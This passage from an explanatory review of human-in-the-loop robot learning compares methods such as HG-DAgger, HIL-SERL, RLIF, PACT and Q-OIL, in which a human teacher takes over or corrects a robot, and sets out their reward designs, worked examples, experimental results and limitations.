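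If either check fails, the robot stops and requests a demonstration. The teacher names an action, and the robot adds it to the training data, retrains and carries it out. While waiting, the robot keeps observing its surroundings and resumes by itself if they change to a situation it is confident about.

A classifier can also be confident but wrong, so the teacher watches the robot's independent actions and corrects them. Unlike in suggestion and correction, the teacher makes these corrections after the robot has begun to act. The robot stores each correction with the state in which it made the decision. For example, if a car drives up too close behind another, the teacher can indicate that it should have changed lanes earlier.

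Chernova and Veloso tested the method in a driving simulator. The car travelled at 60 miles per hour among slower traffic and could stay in its lane or move one lane left or right. One of the researchers was the only teacher. Every version of the method began with the same 300 demonstrated actions.

| Who chose the demonstrations | Total demonstrations | Time in contact with other cars after training |
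|---|---|---|
| Teacher, without corrections | 1,300 | 2.7% |
| Robot, with one fixed threshold | 1,008 | 3.8% |
| Robot, with adjustable thresholds | 504 | 1.9% |
| Teacher, only to correct mistakes | 547 | 0% |
| Both (Confidence-Based Autonomy) | 703 | 0% |

The simulated car was better than the teacher at finding informative situations, but only the teacher's corrections eliminated the last collisions. With corrections alone, the car needed fewer demonstrations than with the full method, but it had 278 collisions during training instead of 188. Asking for help therefore prevented many collisions, though far from all. The simulator also paused whenever the car asked for help, and a real car cannot pause on a motorway.

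### SPARC: the robot announces every action

Confidence-Based Autonomy lets a confident mistake go ahead. In SPARC, the robot announces every action, so the teacher can stop any of them. Senft and colleagues compare this to predictive text on a phone, where the phone suggests a word, the writer accepts or replaces it, and the phone learns from the choice. In Sophie's Kitchen, the procedure is:

1. Sophie selects the action with the highest value in her current state and looks at the object or place it involves.
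2. She waits two seconds for a correction.
3. If the teacher clicks on a different object or place, she carries out that action, which earns a reward of 0.5. If the teacher does nothing, she carries out her own suggestion, which earns 0.25.
4. She updates the value of the action she took and makes her next suggestion.

Unlike guidance, these clicks can select every action. The teacher never gives a reward directly, and a suggestion that the teacher replaces earns nothing.

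The update resembles Q-learning, but it uses the value of the best action in the state Sophie is leaving instead of the state she reaches, so no value spreads back from the finished cake to earlier steps. Senft and colleagues chose this so that anything Sophie learned would come from the teacher.

It also opens the method to an objection that they raise themselves. If Sophie only reproduces the teacher's choices, she could replay them without a learning algorithm. They reply that the value table removes loops from the demonstration, handles variations in teaching, and lets Sophie continue from any state along the route. Teaching varied considerably in their study, where participants found 47 ways to teach her to bake the same cake.

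A small example shows how a loop disappears. Suppose all values start at zero, with the learning rate of 0.3 and discount factor of 0.75 used earlier. The teacher sends Sophie from the shelf to the table, notices that she has forgotten the bowl, and sends her back. At the shelf she suggests the table again, and the teacher tells her to pick up the bowl:

- value of moving to the table: 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15
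- value of picking up the bowl: 0.3 × (0.5 + 0.75 × 0.15) = 0.184

Replaying the recording would repeat the pointless trip to the table. Acting alone, Sophie now picks up the bowl first because that action has the higher value.

### When silence is not approval

SPARC treats a teacher's silence as approval. In *SPARC*, Senft, Lemaignan and colleagues acknowledge that a silent teacher may have reacted too slowly or may not want to interact, but argue that the assumption can still lead to efficient learning because a teacher who controls the robot's actions can correct its course later.

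In the same example, one lapse by the teacher leads to one extra correction. Suppose the teacher looks away when Sophie suggests the table for the second time. Sophie goes there, and the value of the move rises from 0.15 to 0.214. When she is next at the shelf, the teacher tells her to pick up the bowl, but this gives that action a value of only 0.198, so she will suggest the table once more. A second command raises the value of picking up the bowl to 0.337, and she then suggests it herself.

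Repeated lapses are more serious. Senft and colleagues found that Sophie could get stuck in a loop, such as moving left and then right, until the teacher guided her out of it. Their reply also works only for mistakes the teacher can correct afterwards. If a single wrong action can do lasting harm, the teacher has to check every suggestion in time, even if the robot is nearly always right.

### HG-DAgger: taking over a robot that cannot wait

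SPARC waits two seconds before each action, so baking a cake in 28 actions involves 56 seconds of waiting if the teacher never intervenes. A moving car cannot wait two seconds before every action. DAgger avoids the wait by collecting the teacher's labels while the policy drives, but people find such labels hard to give. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018), in *HG-DAgger*, explain that drivers steer by watching how the car responds. If the policy is in control, the teacher turns a wheel that has no effect. If control switches at random between teacher and policy, the car seems to respond late, and the teacher may overcorrect. The labels then no longer show how the teacher would really drive. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Interventions*, add that giving isolated labels on demand is more burdensome than steering without interruption.

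In HG-DAgger (Human-Gated DAgger), the teacher decides when to take control of the robot and when to give it back. The method adds only the states and actions from these takeovers to the training data. After each round, it trains a new policy on all the data collected so far.

The takeovers also provide a measure of risk. The policy consists of several neural networks, and its "doubt" is how much their outputs differ. HG-DAgger records the doubt at the start of each takeover and uses the average of the last quarter of these values as a threshold. In simulation, policies that started above the threshold had about 12 times as many collisions per metre as those that started below it. Kelly and colleagues used the threshold to assess the finished policy and left its use as an automatic safeguard to future work.

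Kelly and colleagues tested HG-DAgger on a road with parked cars that the policy had to weave around. In simulation, it learned faster and more steadily than DAgger or behavioural cloning. They then used a real car with simulated obstacles and a safety driver on board. The HG-DAgger policy had no collisions and never left the road. The DAgger and cloned policies each had one collision, and the DAgger policy left the road once and the cloned policy six times. Each policy drove only about a kilometre, so these differences could easily be due to chance, and Kelly and colleagues advise treating them only as a reason for further tests. They also consider HG-DAgger unsuitable where a person cannot recognise danger and respond quickly.

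### What if the teacher cannot steer the robot?

Robot arms are harder to control than cars, which have a good interface that most adults know how to use. Spencer and colleagues note that people often correct an arm by pushing it, and that the resulting movement may be far from optimal. SPARC avoids this difficulty by letting the teacher choose among whole actions such as "pick up the bowl", and its inventors leave direct control of the motors to other methods.

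One solution is to ask the teacher for relative corrections instead of full commands. Celemin and colleagues describe corrections that only indicate whether the robot should do more or less of something, such as turn further or push less hard. Their method, COrrective Advice Communicated by Humans (COACH, unrelated to the feedback method with the same abbreviation described earlier), changes the action by a fixed amount in the direction the teacher indicates. The teacher sees the effect at once and can correct again. People have used it to teach a humanoid robot to dribble a ball and, in combination with reinforcement learning, to teach a robot to catch a ball in a cup. Some of these teachers could not perform the task themselves, but their robots became better at it than they were. However, a single correction does not specify the right action, so the robot may need several for the same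 situation.

### Expert Intervention Learning: using the moments without a takeover

HG-DAgger discards everything the policy does by itself. In *Expert Intervention Learning*, Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) argue that this can teach a robot to recover from trouble without teaching it to avoid it. In their counter-example, a robot can turn left or right at the start, and turning left always leads to a place where the teacher has to take over. HG-DAgger can learn to copy the teacher's recovery perfectly and still turn left every time, because the takeovers contain no information about the first turn. In practice, HG-DAgger starts from full demonstrations, which would probably include the correct turn, but the example shows that takeovers alone are not enough to teach a robot to avoid trouble.

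Expert Intervention Learning gives each action in each state a cost score, and the policy takes the action with the lowest score. Suppose a robot drives for 40 steps and the teacher then takes over for 10. With the settings that Spencer and colleagues used on a small car, the 50 steps provide three kinds of training data:

- **Steps 1 to 25, good enough:** the teacher saw no need to act, so the robot's actions should have scores no higher than a fixed threshold.
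- **Steps 26 to 40, bad:** they led to the takeover, so the robot's actions should have scores above the threshold.
- **Steps 41 to 50, the teacher's own actions:** each should have a lower score than any other action in the same state.

HG-DAgger would use only the last 10 steps. Training adjusts the scores to reduce violations of these three rules across all the data collected so far. The bad stretch is 15 steps long because the car planned 15 steps (about three metres) ahead, so it had usually been heading for trouble for that long before the teacher stepped in.

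The teacher's silence means less here than in SPARC. It indicates that an action is acceptable, but not necessarily what the teacher would have done. Spencer and colleagues also prove that, under their assumptions, a robot can learn to stay within acceptable behaviour just from knowing when the teacher stepped in. In principle, a teacher who cannot steer the robot could therefore teach it with an emergency stop button.

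Spencer and colleagues tested Expert Intervention Learning on a one-tenth-scale car taking a sharp right turn. It needed 311 steps of human control to produce a policy that avoided collisions, while HG-DAgger needed 223. The cloned policy still collided after 1,680 steps. However, HG-DAgger's final policy weaved and jerked because its data consisted mostly of abrupt rescues. It scored 0.0217 on a measure of jerky steering, compared with 0.0135 for Expert Intervention Learning and 0.0114 for the human driver. Learning from the stretches when the human did not intervene improved the driving, but it reduced the teacher's work only in simulation, not in this test.

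The method depends on the teacher taking over consistently, and the human driver was told to do so as much as possible. In a simulated racing game, Spencer and colleagues tested Expert Intervention Learning and HG-DAgger with a software teacher that judged similar-looking situations very differently. Both methods learned quickly at first and then stopped improving. When the teacher takes over also matters. In another simulation, a teacher who stepped in too early kept the robot from visiting a useful variety of states, and one who stepped in too late gave it too few corrections.

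Celemin and colleagues describe Corrective and Evaluative Interactive Learning, a method that relies less on the teacher's timing. The teacher can take over and can also mark which stretches of the robot's own behaviour are worth learning from. If the teacher is distracted and doesn't step in, that need not count as approval, but the teacher has to judge what the robot does as well as control it. Robots using this method learned to handle objects from camera images in less than an hour.

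### The teacher as a ceiling

Chernova and Veloso concede that the demonstrations limit what Confidence-Based Autonomy can learn. If the teacher always takes a detour, the robot learns the detour. They suggest adding a reward signal or filtering out poor demonstrations, and argue that imitation is a reasonable aim when the teacher is an expert.

Senft and colleagues' reply about loops answers only part of this objection. Sophie could skip the trip to the table because the teacher had also shown her the better action at the shelf. Otherwise, nothing she had learned would have favoured that action. Senft and colleagues expect she would do better with ordinary Q-learning, in which value does spread back from the finished cake. They also argue that people who teach robots mostly want a particular job done their way, so a robot that matches its teacher is good enough. To surpass its teacher, the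 robot would have to explore and, like a robot that learns from approval, would need a separate source of reward.

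## The case for takeovers followed by reinforcement learning

Most recent work on physical robots combines takeovers with reinforcement learning, so that the robot can go beyond what its teacher shows it. The teacher takes over when the robot is stuck or at risk, and the robot learns from every step, including those the teacher controlled. The takeovers bring the robot to states it would rarely reach by chance, and the reward determines which of the teacher's actions the robot keeps.

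The usual reference point is HIL-SERL (Human-in-the-Loop Sample-Efficient Robotic Reinforcement Learning). Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024) at the University of California, Berkeley, introduced it in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*.

### How HIL-SERL trains a robot

1. The operator steers the arm to collect about 200 examples of the finished task and 1,000 of the unfinished task, which takes around five minutes. A neural network learns to tell them apart from camera images. This success detector is usually right more than 95% of the time, and the operator adds examples if it keeps making the same mistake.
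2. The operator performs the task 20 to 30 times. These recordings go into a demonstration store.
3. The robot attempts the task with its own policy while the operator watches, holding a SpaceMouse, a hand controller that steers the arm in three dimensions. The operator can take over at any step, and several times in one attempt.
4. The computer saves the steps under the operator's control in both the demonstration store and a second store for experience. It saves the robot's own steps only in the experience store.
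5. Meanwhile, a learning program draws half of each training batch from each store, updates the policy, and regularly sends the new version to the robot.

The reward is 1 when the detector recognises success and 0 otherwise, apart from a small penalty for using the gripper in tasks that involve grasping.

Saving takeovers in both the demonstration store and the experience store gives them extra weight in training. Suppose the demonstrations contain 2,000 steps and the robot has since taken 20,000, of which the operator controlled 2,000. The demonstration store then holds 4,000 steps and the experience store 20,000. If the learner samples equally from the two stores, it will use each takeover step six times as often as each of the robot's own steps. Human actions will make up 55% of the training data, although the operator controlled the robot for only 10% of those 20,000 steps.

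The learner has two main parts, a critic and a policy, both neural networks. The critic estimates action values, much as the table does in Q-learning. A robot arm can move in infinitely many ways, so the critic cannot compare every possible next action and instead uses the one the current policy would choose. The policy then shifts towards actions with higher estimated values, with a small bonus for keeping its choices varied.

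HG-DAgger trains the policy to reproduce every takeover. In HIL-SERL, by contrast, the operator's actions gain value only if they lead to success, and more if success comes soon. With a discount factor of 0.98, success 50 steps away is worth 0.36 and success 25 steps away is worth 0.60. Training therefore favors a policy that drops the operator's hesitations.

Luo and colleagues took over often at first and less as the policy improved. In their experience, the robot learned faster when the operator made specific corrections and otherwise let it explore. They warn against repeatedly steering the robot all the way to success, especially early on, because the critic then overestimates action values and training can become unstable.

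### What HIL-SERL achieved, and what came after

The tests covered seven tasks with one or two robot arms. The table compares a selection of the results with those of imitation policies. In the first five rows, the imitation policies learned through HG-DAgger from the same number of attempts and a similar number of takeovers as the reinforcement learning policies. In the last two rows, they learned by copying 50 and 200 demonstrations, respectively.

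| Task | Training time | Success: imitation | Success: HIL-SERL | Seconds per attempt: imitation | Seconds per attempt: HIL-SERL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insert a memory card | 1.5 h | 29% | 100% | 8.3 | 4.8 |
| Pick up and plug in a USB cable | 2.5 h | 26% | 100% | 13.4 | 6.7 |
| Fit a car dashboard panel | 2 h | 41% | 100% | 20.3 | 8.8 |
| Pass an object between two arms | 2.5 h | 79% | 100% | 16.1 | 13.6 |
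| Fit a timing belt | 6 h | 2% | 100% | 9.1 | 7.2 |
| Whip a block out of a Jenga tower | 1.25 h | 8% | 100% | – | – |
| Flip an object in a pan | 1 h | 46% | 100% | 3.9 | 3.8 |

Each success rate comes from 100 attempts, so even a perfect score is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 3%. On most tasks, though, the gap between this method and imitation is far too large to be due to chance.

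Takeovers improved results on some tasks but not others. When Luo and colleagues replaced them with a larger set of 200 demonstrations, success fell to 48% for the memory card and 0% for the dashboard, but stayed at 100% for the pan. Without demonstrations or takeovers, the robot failed at all three. The Jenga robot learned from 30 demonstrations and its own practice, because correcting a whip in mid-swing is impractical. The evidence for takeovers therefore comes from tasks slow enough for a person to react.

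Many later systems extend HIL-SERL. Iavorskaia, Dietz and colleagues (2026) list several in *Res-HIL*: ConRFT applies human-guided reinforcement learning to large pretrained robot models, SHaRe-RL adds knowledge about the structure of industrial assembly tasks, and E2HiL selects which takeover data to learn from. *ReF-HIL* (2026) changes how the critic values actions close to the operator's. Other extensions, described below, change what the robot infers from a takeover.

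### RLIF: the takeover as a sign of bad behaviour

HIL-SERL learns from what the operator does during a takeover, but not from the operator's decision to take over. A year earlier, Luo, Dong and colleagues (2023) had built *RLIF* (Reinforcement Learning via Intervention Feedback), a method whose reward depends only on that decision. The step just before a takeover earns −1 and every other step earns 0. Completing the task earns no reward, so RLIF needs no success detector.

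RLIF's critic also assigns blame for a takeover to the actions that led to it. With a discount factor of 0.98, an action that leads to a takeover 20 steps later has a value of about −0.67. Expert Intervention Learning also treats the steps before a takeover as bad, but it always counts back a fixed number of steps, whereas RLIF can trace the problem back to where it began.

Luo and colleagues argue that people often find it easier to notice a mistake than to correct it well. For example, a safety driver may notice danger and brake hard just before a collision, but hard braking is poor behavior for the learning system to copy.

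In a test with a human operator, a real robot arm trained with RLIF learned in 20 minutes to fit a peg into a matching hole with 1.5 mm of tolerance, with 100% success. It also learned to unfold a cloth with 95% success. Cloth unfolding suits the method because it is hard to write a program that recognises a properly unfolded cloth. However, RLIF doesn't reward the robot for finishing, so a robot that stood still would earn a perfect score unless the teacher also took over when it was idle.

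### Res-HIL: small corrections to a fixed policy

HIL-SERL learns the whole task during training on the robot, even if a policy that works half the time already exists. Res-HIL, from September 2026, starts with an imitation policy trained on 20 demonstrations and never changes it. A second network adds a correction to each command:

command = imitation policy's command + correction

The corrections start at zero, so the robot at first behaves exactly like the imitation policy. During a takeover, the target for the correction is the difference between the operator's command and the imitation policy's. If the policy would move the gripper 2 mm to the right and the operator moves it 5 mm, the target is 3 mm to the right. The second network learns both from these targets and by reinforcement learning.

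Res-HIL also gives a small penalty to the behaviour that led to the takeover. The last three steps before a takeover lose 0.05, 0.03 and 0.018 in reward, with the largest penalty on the step closest to the takeover. Only the first two takeovers in an attempt are penalised. Success earns 10 and failure −2, so completing the task always matters far more than avoiding a takeover.

Iavorskaia and colleagues trained each method three times per task and tested it from 50 starting positions. Training lasted 20 minutes for the easy peg task and 45 minutes for the others.

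| Task | Imitation, 20 demonstrations | Imitation, 100 demonstrations | HIL-SERL | Res-HIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peg, easy | 36% | 84% | 100% | 100% |
| Peg, hard | 28% | 60% | 94% | 96% |
| Vent lid | 44% | 80% | 84% | 100% |
| Cable, two cameras | 46% | 80% | 0% | 88% |
| Cable, three cameras | 70% | 92% | 0% | 100% |

On the peg tasks, Res-HIL's main advantage was faster learning. After ten minutes on the hard version, it had reached 64%, compared with 30% for HIL-SERL. The cable task requires routing a cable around an obstacle and then plugging it in. HIL-SERL never solved it in the time allowed, while Res-HIL could build on a policy that already solved it about half the time or more.

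The saving in human time is smaller than it appears in the table. Recording 100 cable demonstrations took about an hour. At that rate, Res-HIL's 20 demonstrations would take 12 minutes, and its 45 minutes of supervised training bring the total to 57 minutes. With about the same amount of human time, Res-HIL did eight percentage points better than imitation on both versions of the cable task.

Res-HIL also depends heavily on the quality of the takeovers. On the easy peg task, it reached 100% in eight minutes. It reached 92% in 30 minutes without the penalty before takeovers, and only 20% without direct imitation of the operator's actions.

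### Can the robot outgrow its teacher?

Luo and colleagues describe HIL-SERL's speed as superhuman. Their main results compare HIL-SERL, which averaged 5.4 seconds per attempt, with policies that imitate the operator, which averaged 9.6. This is good evidence that the robot improved on what it was shown, but it does not measure how fast a practised operator could do the task. The robot also learned to recover when it got stuck fitting the dashboard, by lifting both arms to break contact and trying again.

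The RLIF experiments test the claim more directly because they used simulated teachers of known ability. Each teacher had a policy for acting and a separate estimate of action values for judging the robot. Under informed timing, the teacher nearly always took over when it judged its own action better than the robot's by some margin. The table gives results for a simulated two-legged walker, on a scale where 100 is a reference expert's score.

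| Teacher's own score | HG-DAgger, random takeovers | RLIF, random takeovers | RLIF, informed takeovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| about 110 | 113 | 107 | 109 |
| about 70 | 70 | 76 | 100 |
| about 20 | 20 | 19 | 103 |

HG-DAgger ended almost exactly at its teacher's level. It did worse, at 54, 45 and 12, when takeovers were triggered by the difference between the teacher's action and the robot's. RLIF far outperformed the weakest teacher, but only when the takeovers were well timed. That teacher walked poorly but was a good judge of walking. When Luo and colleagues made the teachers worse judges, the robots performed worse too.

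Their theory leads to the same conclusion. Call the reward a policy misses, compared with the best possible policy, its shortfall. Let J be the shortfall of the policy the teacher has in mind when judging, and A the shortfall of the teacher's own actions. Then

shortfall with RLIF ≤ min(J, A) + δε / (1 − γ)

shortfall with DAgger ≤ A + δε / (1 − γ)

δ is how much worse the robot's action must be than the teacher's before the teacher takes over, and ε is how often the robot's choices differ from the teacher's. If J is 10 and A is 80, RLIF's limit is 10 plus the last term and DAgger's is 80 plus the last term. The proof assumes that takeovers mostly happen when the robot's action is worse by more than δ, and that the teacher would accept a robot that acted as the teacher does.

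A robot can therefore improve on how its teacher performs the task, but it still depends on someone's judgement of what counts as good. In HIL-SERL, that judgement is built into the success detector. The vent task in the Res-HIL experiments shows how this can go wrong. The robot was supposed to insert one edge of the lid and then the other, because other ways could damage the parts. HIL-SERL sometimes pushed the lid straight through the opening, which its teacher would not have done. Its score was 84%, but it would have been 100% if every attempt that got the lid in had counted as a success.

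### How eight people actually took over

RLIF's informed teachers were programs standing in for humans. In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) checked the assumptions behind such programs against real human behaviour. Eight people with experience of steering robots each supervised a simulated arm on three tasks while it learned with HIL-SERL. This produced 24 training runs and about 200,000 steps, some 40,000 of them under human control. For each task, the researchers also trained a separate reference policy and critic, which they used to score the human's and the robot's actions.

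People tended to take over when the robot's progress had stalled or reversed over the preceding steps, rather than in reaction to single bad actions. The robot's actions scored about the same just before takeovers as at other times. A rule based on stalled progress caught 61% of takeovers, compared with 45% for a rule based on bad actions. But more than four in five of the stalled-progress rule's predictions were false alarms, so much of people's timing remains unexplained.

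This helps RLIF, since a robot that stood still would provoke takeovers. But it also makes it harder to tell which steps were at fault, because the step just before a takeover may be no worse than many before it.

The corrections were often poor. The human's action scored higher than the robot's in only 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections, where a coin toss would give 50%. To measure how much time poor actions wasted, Teegavarapu and colleagues estimated the number of steps left to the goal from the value of each state. They could do this because only success earns a reward, so a state n steps from the goal has a value of about γⁿ. They divided the steps left after the chosen action by the steps left after the best action. The ratio averaged 1.91 for demonstrations and 3.16 for takeovers. At a ratio of 3.16, the chosen action leaves about 63 steps when the best action would leave 20. In 30% of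 takeovers, the robot was further from the goal at the end than at the start.

These numbers probably make people look somewhat worse than they were. The reference critic had learned one good way to do each task, so a person could lose points for a sound plan, such as grasping an object from the other side. Teegavarapu and colleagues attribute part of the gap between the human's actions and the finished policy's to such differences in strategy. Ratios also become large near the goal, where few steps remain after the best action. The participants worked from two camera views and could move the simulated gripper but not rotate it. Still, they were experienced, and all eight gave worse actions in takeovers than in demonstrations. A person taking over has to start from the robot's mistake instead of the comfortable position where a demonstration begins.

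### Giving credit and blame to the right steps

A good takeover can also mislead the robot. Suppose the robot drifts off course, the operator rescues it, and the task succeeds 50 steps after the drift began. With a discount factor of 0.98, the critic will assign the first wrong move a value of up to 0.36, even though the task succeeded in spite of that move. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) propose a method called PACT to address this in *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation*.

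PACT first learns from 20 demonstrations to estimate how far along the task is, from 0 at the start to 1 at the end. After an attempt with a takeover, it looks for the point where estimated progress dropped by more than 0.045 within four steps. It treats the stretch from that point until progress recovers, or until the takeover, as bad.

PACT then compares the critic's values for the operator's action and the action the robot would have taken at the moment of the takeover. If the robot's action has the higher value, PACT treats this as an error and lowers the values along the bad stretch by up to the difference. For example, if the robot's action has a value of 0.50 and the operator's 0.40, the reduction is 0.10 at the end of the stretch but only 0.005 at the beginning, where the evidence of a mistake is weaker. PACT also moves the policy directly towards the operator's action and away from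 its own.

On five tasks with a real robot arm, PACT had an average success rate of 82.5%, compared with 58.0% for HIL-SERL. It also had a lower average takeover rate (32.3% versus 47.1%) and a shorter average training time (63 minutes versus 81). The largest gain was on the hardest task, moving a part from one peg to another, where success rose from 10% to 62.5%. In a separate test on one task, success after 30 minutes was 90% with the full method and 60% without value correction.

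The correction seems to overshoot. Liu and colleagues compared the critic's estimates on bad stretches with the rewards that followed. HIL-SERL's estimates were 0.02 to 0.11 too high, while PACT's were 0.04 to 0.15 too low, and PACT's error was larger in four of the five tasks. Some of PACT's underestimation is intended, because the rewards that followed reflect the operator's rescue. A more serious concern is that PACT always assumes the operator's action is better. If the eight supervisors are typical, that assumption is wrong in a third to a half of cases.

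Poor takeovers are almost unavoidable with humanoid robots. In *ROVE* (2026), from the robot maker XPENG and three universities, the operator wears motion-capture equipment and a virtual-reality headset and has to match the robot's posture before taking over. Even skilled operators then hesitate, pull a hand back or need time to adjust. ROVE therefore divides each attempt into the robot's own part, the operator's adjustment and the actual recovery. It subtracts 1 point for every step and 500 for failure. It also subtracts 500 at the end of the adjustment stage, so that everything up to that point counts as having led to failure.

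ROVE's critic is also optimistic. It gives a weight of 0.7 to outcomes better than its estimate and 0.3 to worse ones. If the same situation led equally often to −100 and −400, an ordinary critic would estimate the average, −250, while ROVE's would estimate −190. A clumsy recovery therefore lowers the estimate less when a good recovery is possible. ROVE then labels short action sequences as good if they are in the top 30% for improving the situation, and as bad otherwise. The policy learns from both kinds and their labels, and ROVE steers the robot towards the good kind when it acts.

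Over three rounds of practice and retraining, success at wiping marks off a whiteboard rose from 45% to 80%, and at putting bread in a toaster from 56.7% to 86.7%. HG-DAgger, which copied all the takeovers, did worse on both tasks than the policy trained on demonstrations alone, and its robot often hesitated. This is the clearest sign in these experiments that poor takeovers can do harm. The evidence for ROVE's exact division into stages is weaker. Moving the 500-point penalty to the start of the takeover, with other settings unchanged, lowered success from 65% to 50%, but each version had 20 trials, so this was a drop from 13 successes to 10.

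### Following the teacher only so far

PACT and ROVE change which steps get credit. OHP-RL and Q-OIL limit how strongly a takeover can influence the policy.

Mo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *OHP-RL*, treat a takeover as a preference: in this state, the operator preferred one action to another. The policy moves towards the preferred action and away from the rejected one, with a strength between 0 and 1 that depends on the state. A separate network, the gate, learns this strength. Its target at a takeover state is

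σ( Q(s, operator's action) − Q(s, policy's current action) )

where σ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1, with σ(0) = 0.5. If the operator's action has a value of 0.6 and the policy's 0.2, the target is σ(0.4), or about 0.60. If the values are reversed, it is 0.40. In states without takeovers, the target is 0.

The gate reduces the operator's influence but does not eliminate it. With a single reward of 1 for success, the two values can differ by at most about 1, so the target stays roughly between 0.27 and 0.73. Varying the strength still helped, as success at pressing a bell fell from 100% to 76% when the strength was fixed at 0.5.

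On three tasks with a real arm, OHP-RL did best or tied for best:

| Task | HG-DAgger | HIL-SERL | SILRI | OHP-RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press a bell | 64% | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| Push a ball | 26% | 36% | 46% | 70% |
| Move a sandbag | 12% | 16% | 66% | 68% |

SILRI is a rival method that trains an extra policy to imitate the takeovers and keeps the robot close to that policy. Mo and colleagues also tested SILRI and OHP-RL with deliberately crude takeovers, in which the operator moved the arm away from danger but no closer to the goal. On the sandbag task, SILRI fell from 66% to 30%. OHP-RL fell less, but still substantially, from 68% to 52%.

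Q-OIL treats a takeover as a hint about where to explore, so each step under human control earns a small bonus on top of the task reward. A bonus for being rescued could easily cause the same kind of loop as repeated praise. With a bonus of 0.1 per step and a discount factor of 0.99, a takeover of 20 steps is worth 1.82 while success is worth 1, so the robot would learn to get stuck.

Teegavarapu and colleagues avoid this by training two critics:

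- task critic: r + γ Q_task(s′, a′)
- optimistic critic: r + bonus + γ Q_task(s′, a′)

The policy follows the optimistic critic, but both critics estimate the value of future steps using the task critic, which never includes a bonus. A takeover action's estimated value therefore rises by at most 0.1, and the steps that led to the takeover gain nothing. As takeovers become rarer, fewer steps receive a bonus, and the policy increasingly learns from the task reward alone. Q-OIL also imitates the operator's actions, but with a low weight.

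In a comparison of six methods on two simulated tasks, with four human supervisors, Q-OIL learned best and needed the fewest takeovers, while HIL-SERL and RLIF failed to learn in the steps allowed. On three tasks with a real arm and one supervisor, Q-OIL's success rate was 10 to 50 percentage points higher than other methods', with almost 30% less human effort. Q-OIL also improved a large pretrained model on two tasks for a pair of arms. The model put a bottle in a backpack's side pocket in 50% of trials and poured coffee beans in 70%, compared with 0% and 30% for a method that combined reinforcement learning with imitation of the takeovers. The coffee result comes from only ten trials per method.

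### What each method assumes about the teacher

| Method | How it treats a takeover | What the teacher has to get right |
|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | An example to copy | The actions |
| HIL-SERL | Useful experience, which the task reward will sort out | Reaching useful states, without always finishing the task |
| RLIF | A sign that the robot was doing badly | The timing |
| Res-HIL | A correction to copy and a mild warning | The actions, and to a lesser degree the timing |
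| PACT | Proof that the robot's action was worse | The first action of each takeover |
| ROVE | A mixture of fumbling and recovery | At least some good recoveries |
| OHP-RL | A preference, to follow less as the policy improves | The general direction |
| Q-OIL | A hint about where to explore | Being right often enough to beat random exploration |

The assumptions of ROVE, OHP-RL and Q-OIL fit the behaviour of the eight supervisors best, but these methods do not always perform best. When Teegavarapu and colleagues repeated their simulations with teachers of different quality, Q-OIL's lead was largest with the weakest teachers. With a perfect teacher, most methods learned quickly and HG-DAgger was competitive. Res-HIL, which relies on copying, reached 88% or more on every task, possibly because its operators followed a strict rule about when to take over and when to let go.

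No experiment compares all these methods, and results for their common baseline, HIL-SERL, vary widely. It succeeded every time in its inventors' tests, 58% of the time on average in those of Liu and colleagues, and 16% of the time on the sandbag and 0% on the cable. The later experiments often used different tasks and less training time, and researchers usually know best how to get good results from their own method. The improvements over HIL-SERL are probably real, since several groups found them independently, but their size is uncertain.

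### What the robot still needs from people

All of these methods except RLIF and HG-DAgger need a signal of success, and a detector with over 95% accuracy may not be enough. If it wrongly reports success on 1% of images and an attempt has 100 images, the chance of at least one false reward is 63%, assuming the errors are independent. Leaving out the task reward worked poorly in the experiments of Mo and colleagues. OHP-RL without reinforcement learning pressed the bell in only 34% of trials, and HACO, which learns from takeovers alone, scored 0%, 6% and 4% on the three tasks. Mo and colleagues also found that robots learned less reliably when success was hard to recognise from the cameras, as it probably is in many household tasks.

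The operator also needs skill. The eight supervisors already knew how to steer robots and still gave poor corrections, so beginners might do worse. Teaching by feedback doesn't require this skill. RLIF could in principle do without it too, since a teacher could just stop the robot, but in its published tests on a real arm, an operator took over.

Finally, a person has to be present throughout training. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, people controlled the robot for about a third of the steps even with PACT, and for nearly half with HIL-SERL. They have to watch the remaining steps, and in many of these experiments they also put the objects back after each attempt. ROVE needs both a supervisor and an operator in motion-capture equipment. An hour or two of this work may be worthwhile for a factory that will repeat the task thousands of times. It is harder to justify for a robot that needs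 many different skills, because HIL-SERL learns each task from scratch, and Luo and colleagues do not know whether it can handle much longer tasks.

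## Studies in which people taught by both methods

Most of the experiments described so far tested one way of teaching, or used an expert or a computer program as the teacher. In two user studies, the same people taught the same task both by feedback and by direct control. In both, people did much better with a form of direct control. However, both studies put interactive reinforcement learning at a disadvantage that had little to do with feedback itself, and each research team included someone who had helped to invent the method that did better.

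### Ten minutes to teach a robot to catch bugs

Suay (2016) gives a full account of the earlier study, which Suay, Toris and Chernova published in 2012. A small humanoid robot called Nao sat at a table where three toy bugs crawled around, turning whenever they bumped into something. The robot had to clear them away using three ready-made actions: picking up a bug with a magnet in its right hand, sweeping a bug towards the pick-up spot with a brush in its left hand, or waiting for a second. If the bug nearest to the pick-up spot was in a small zone in front of the robot, the right action was to pick up. If that bug was in a zone to the side, the robot should sweep, and if it was anywhere else, the robot should wait.

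The 31 participants were 18 to 35 years old. Six described themselves as expert roboticists and 14 as novices, and 11 had no background in robotics. Each spent ten minutes on each of three methods, in an order that varied between groups. With Interactive Reinforcement Learning, they used a screen to reward or punish the robot's actions and give guidance. With Confidence-Based Autonomy, they chose an action when the robot asked for help, and corrected its mistakes. With Behavior Networks, they taught by moving the robot's arms, and the robot turned each demonstration into a plan with rules about which steps had to come before others.

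The researchers then checked which action each robot would choose for every possible position of a bug. Confidence-Based Autonomy produced the most accurate choices for picking up and sweeping. Interactive Reinforcement Learning came second, but no robot taught by it chose correctly in more than about 22% of positions.

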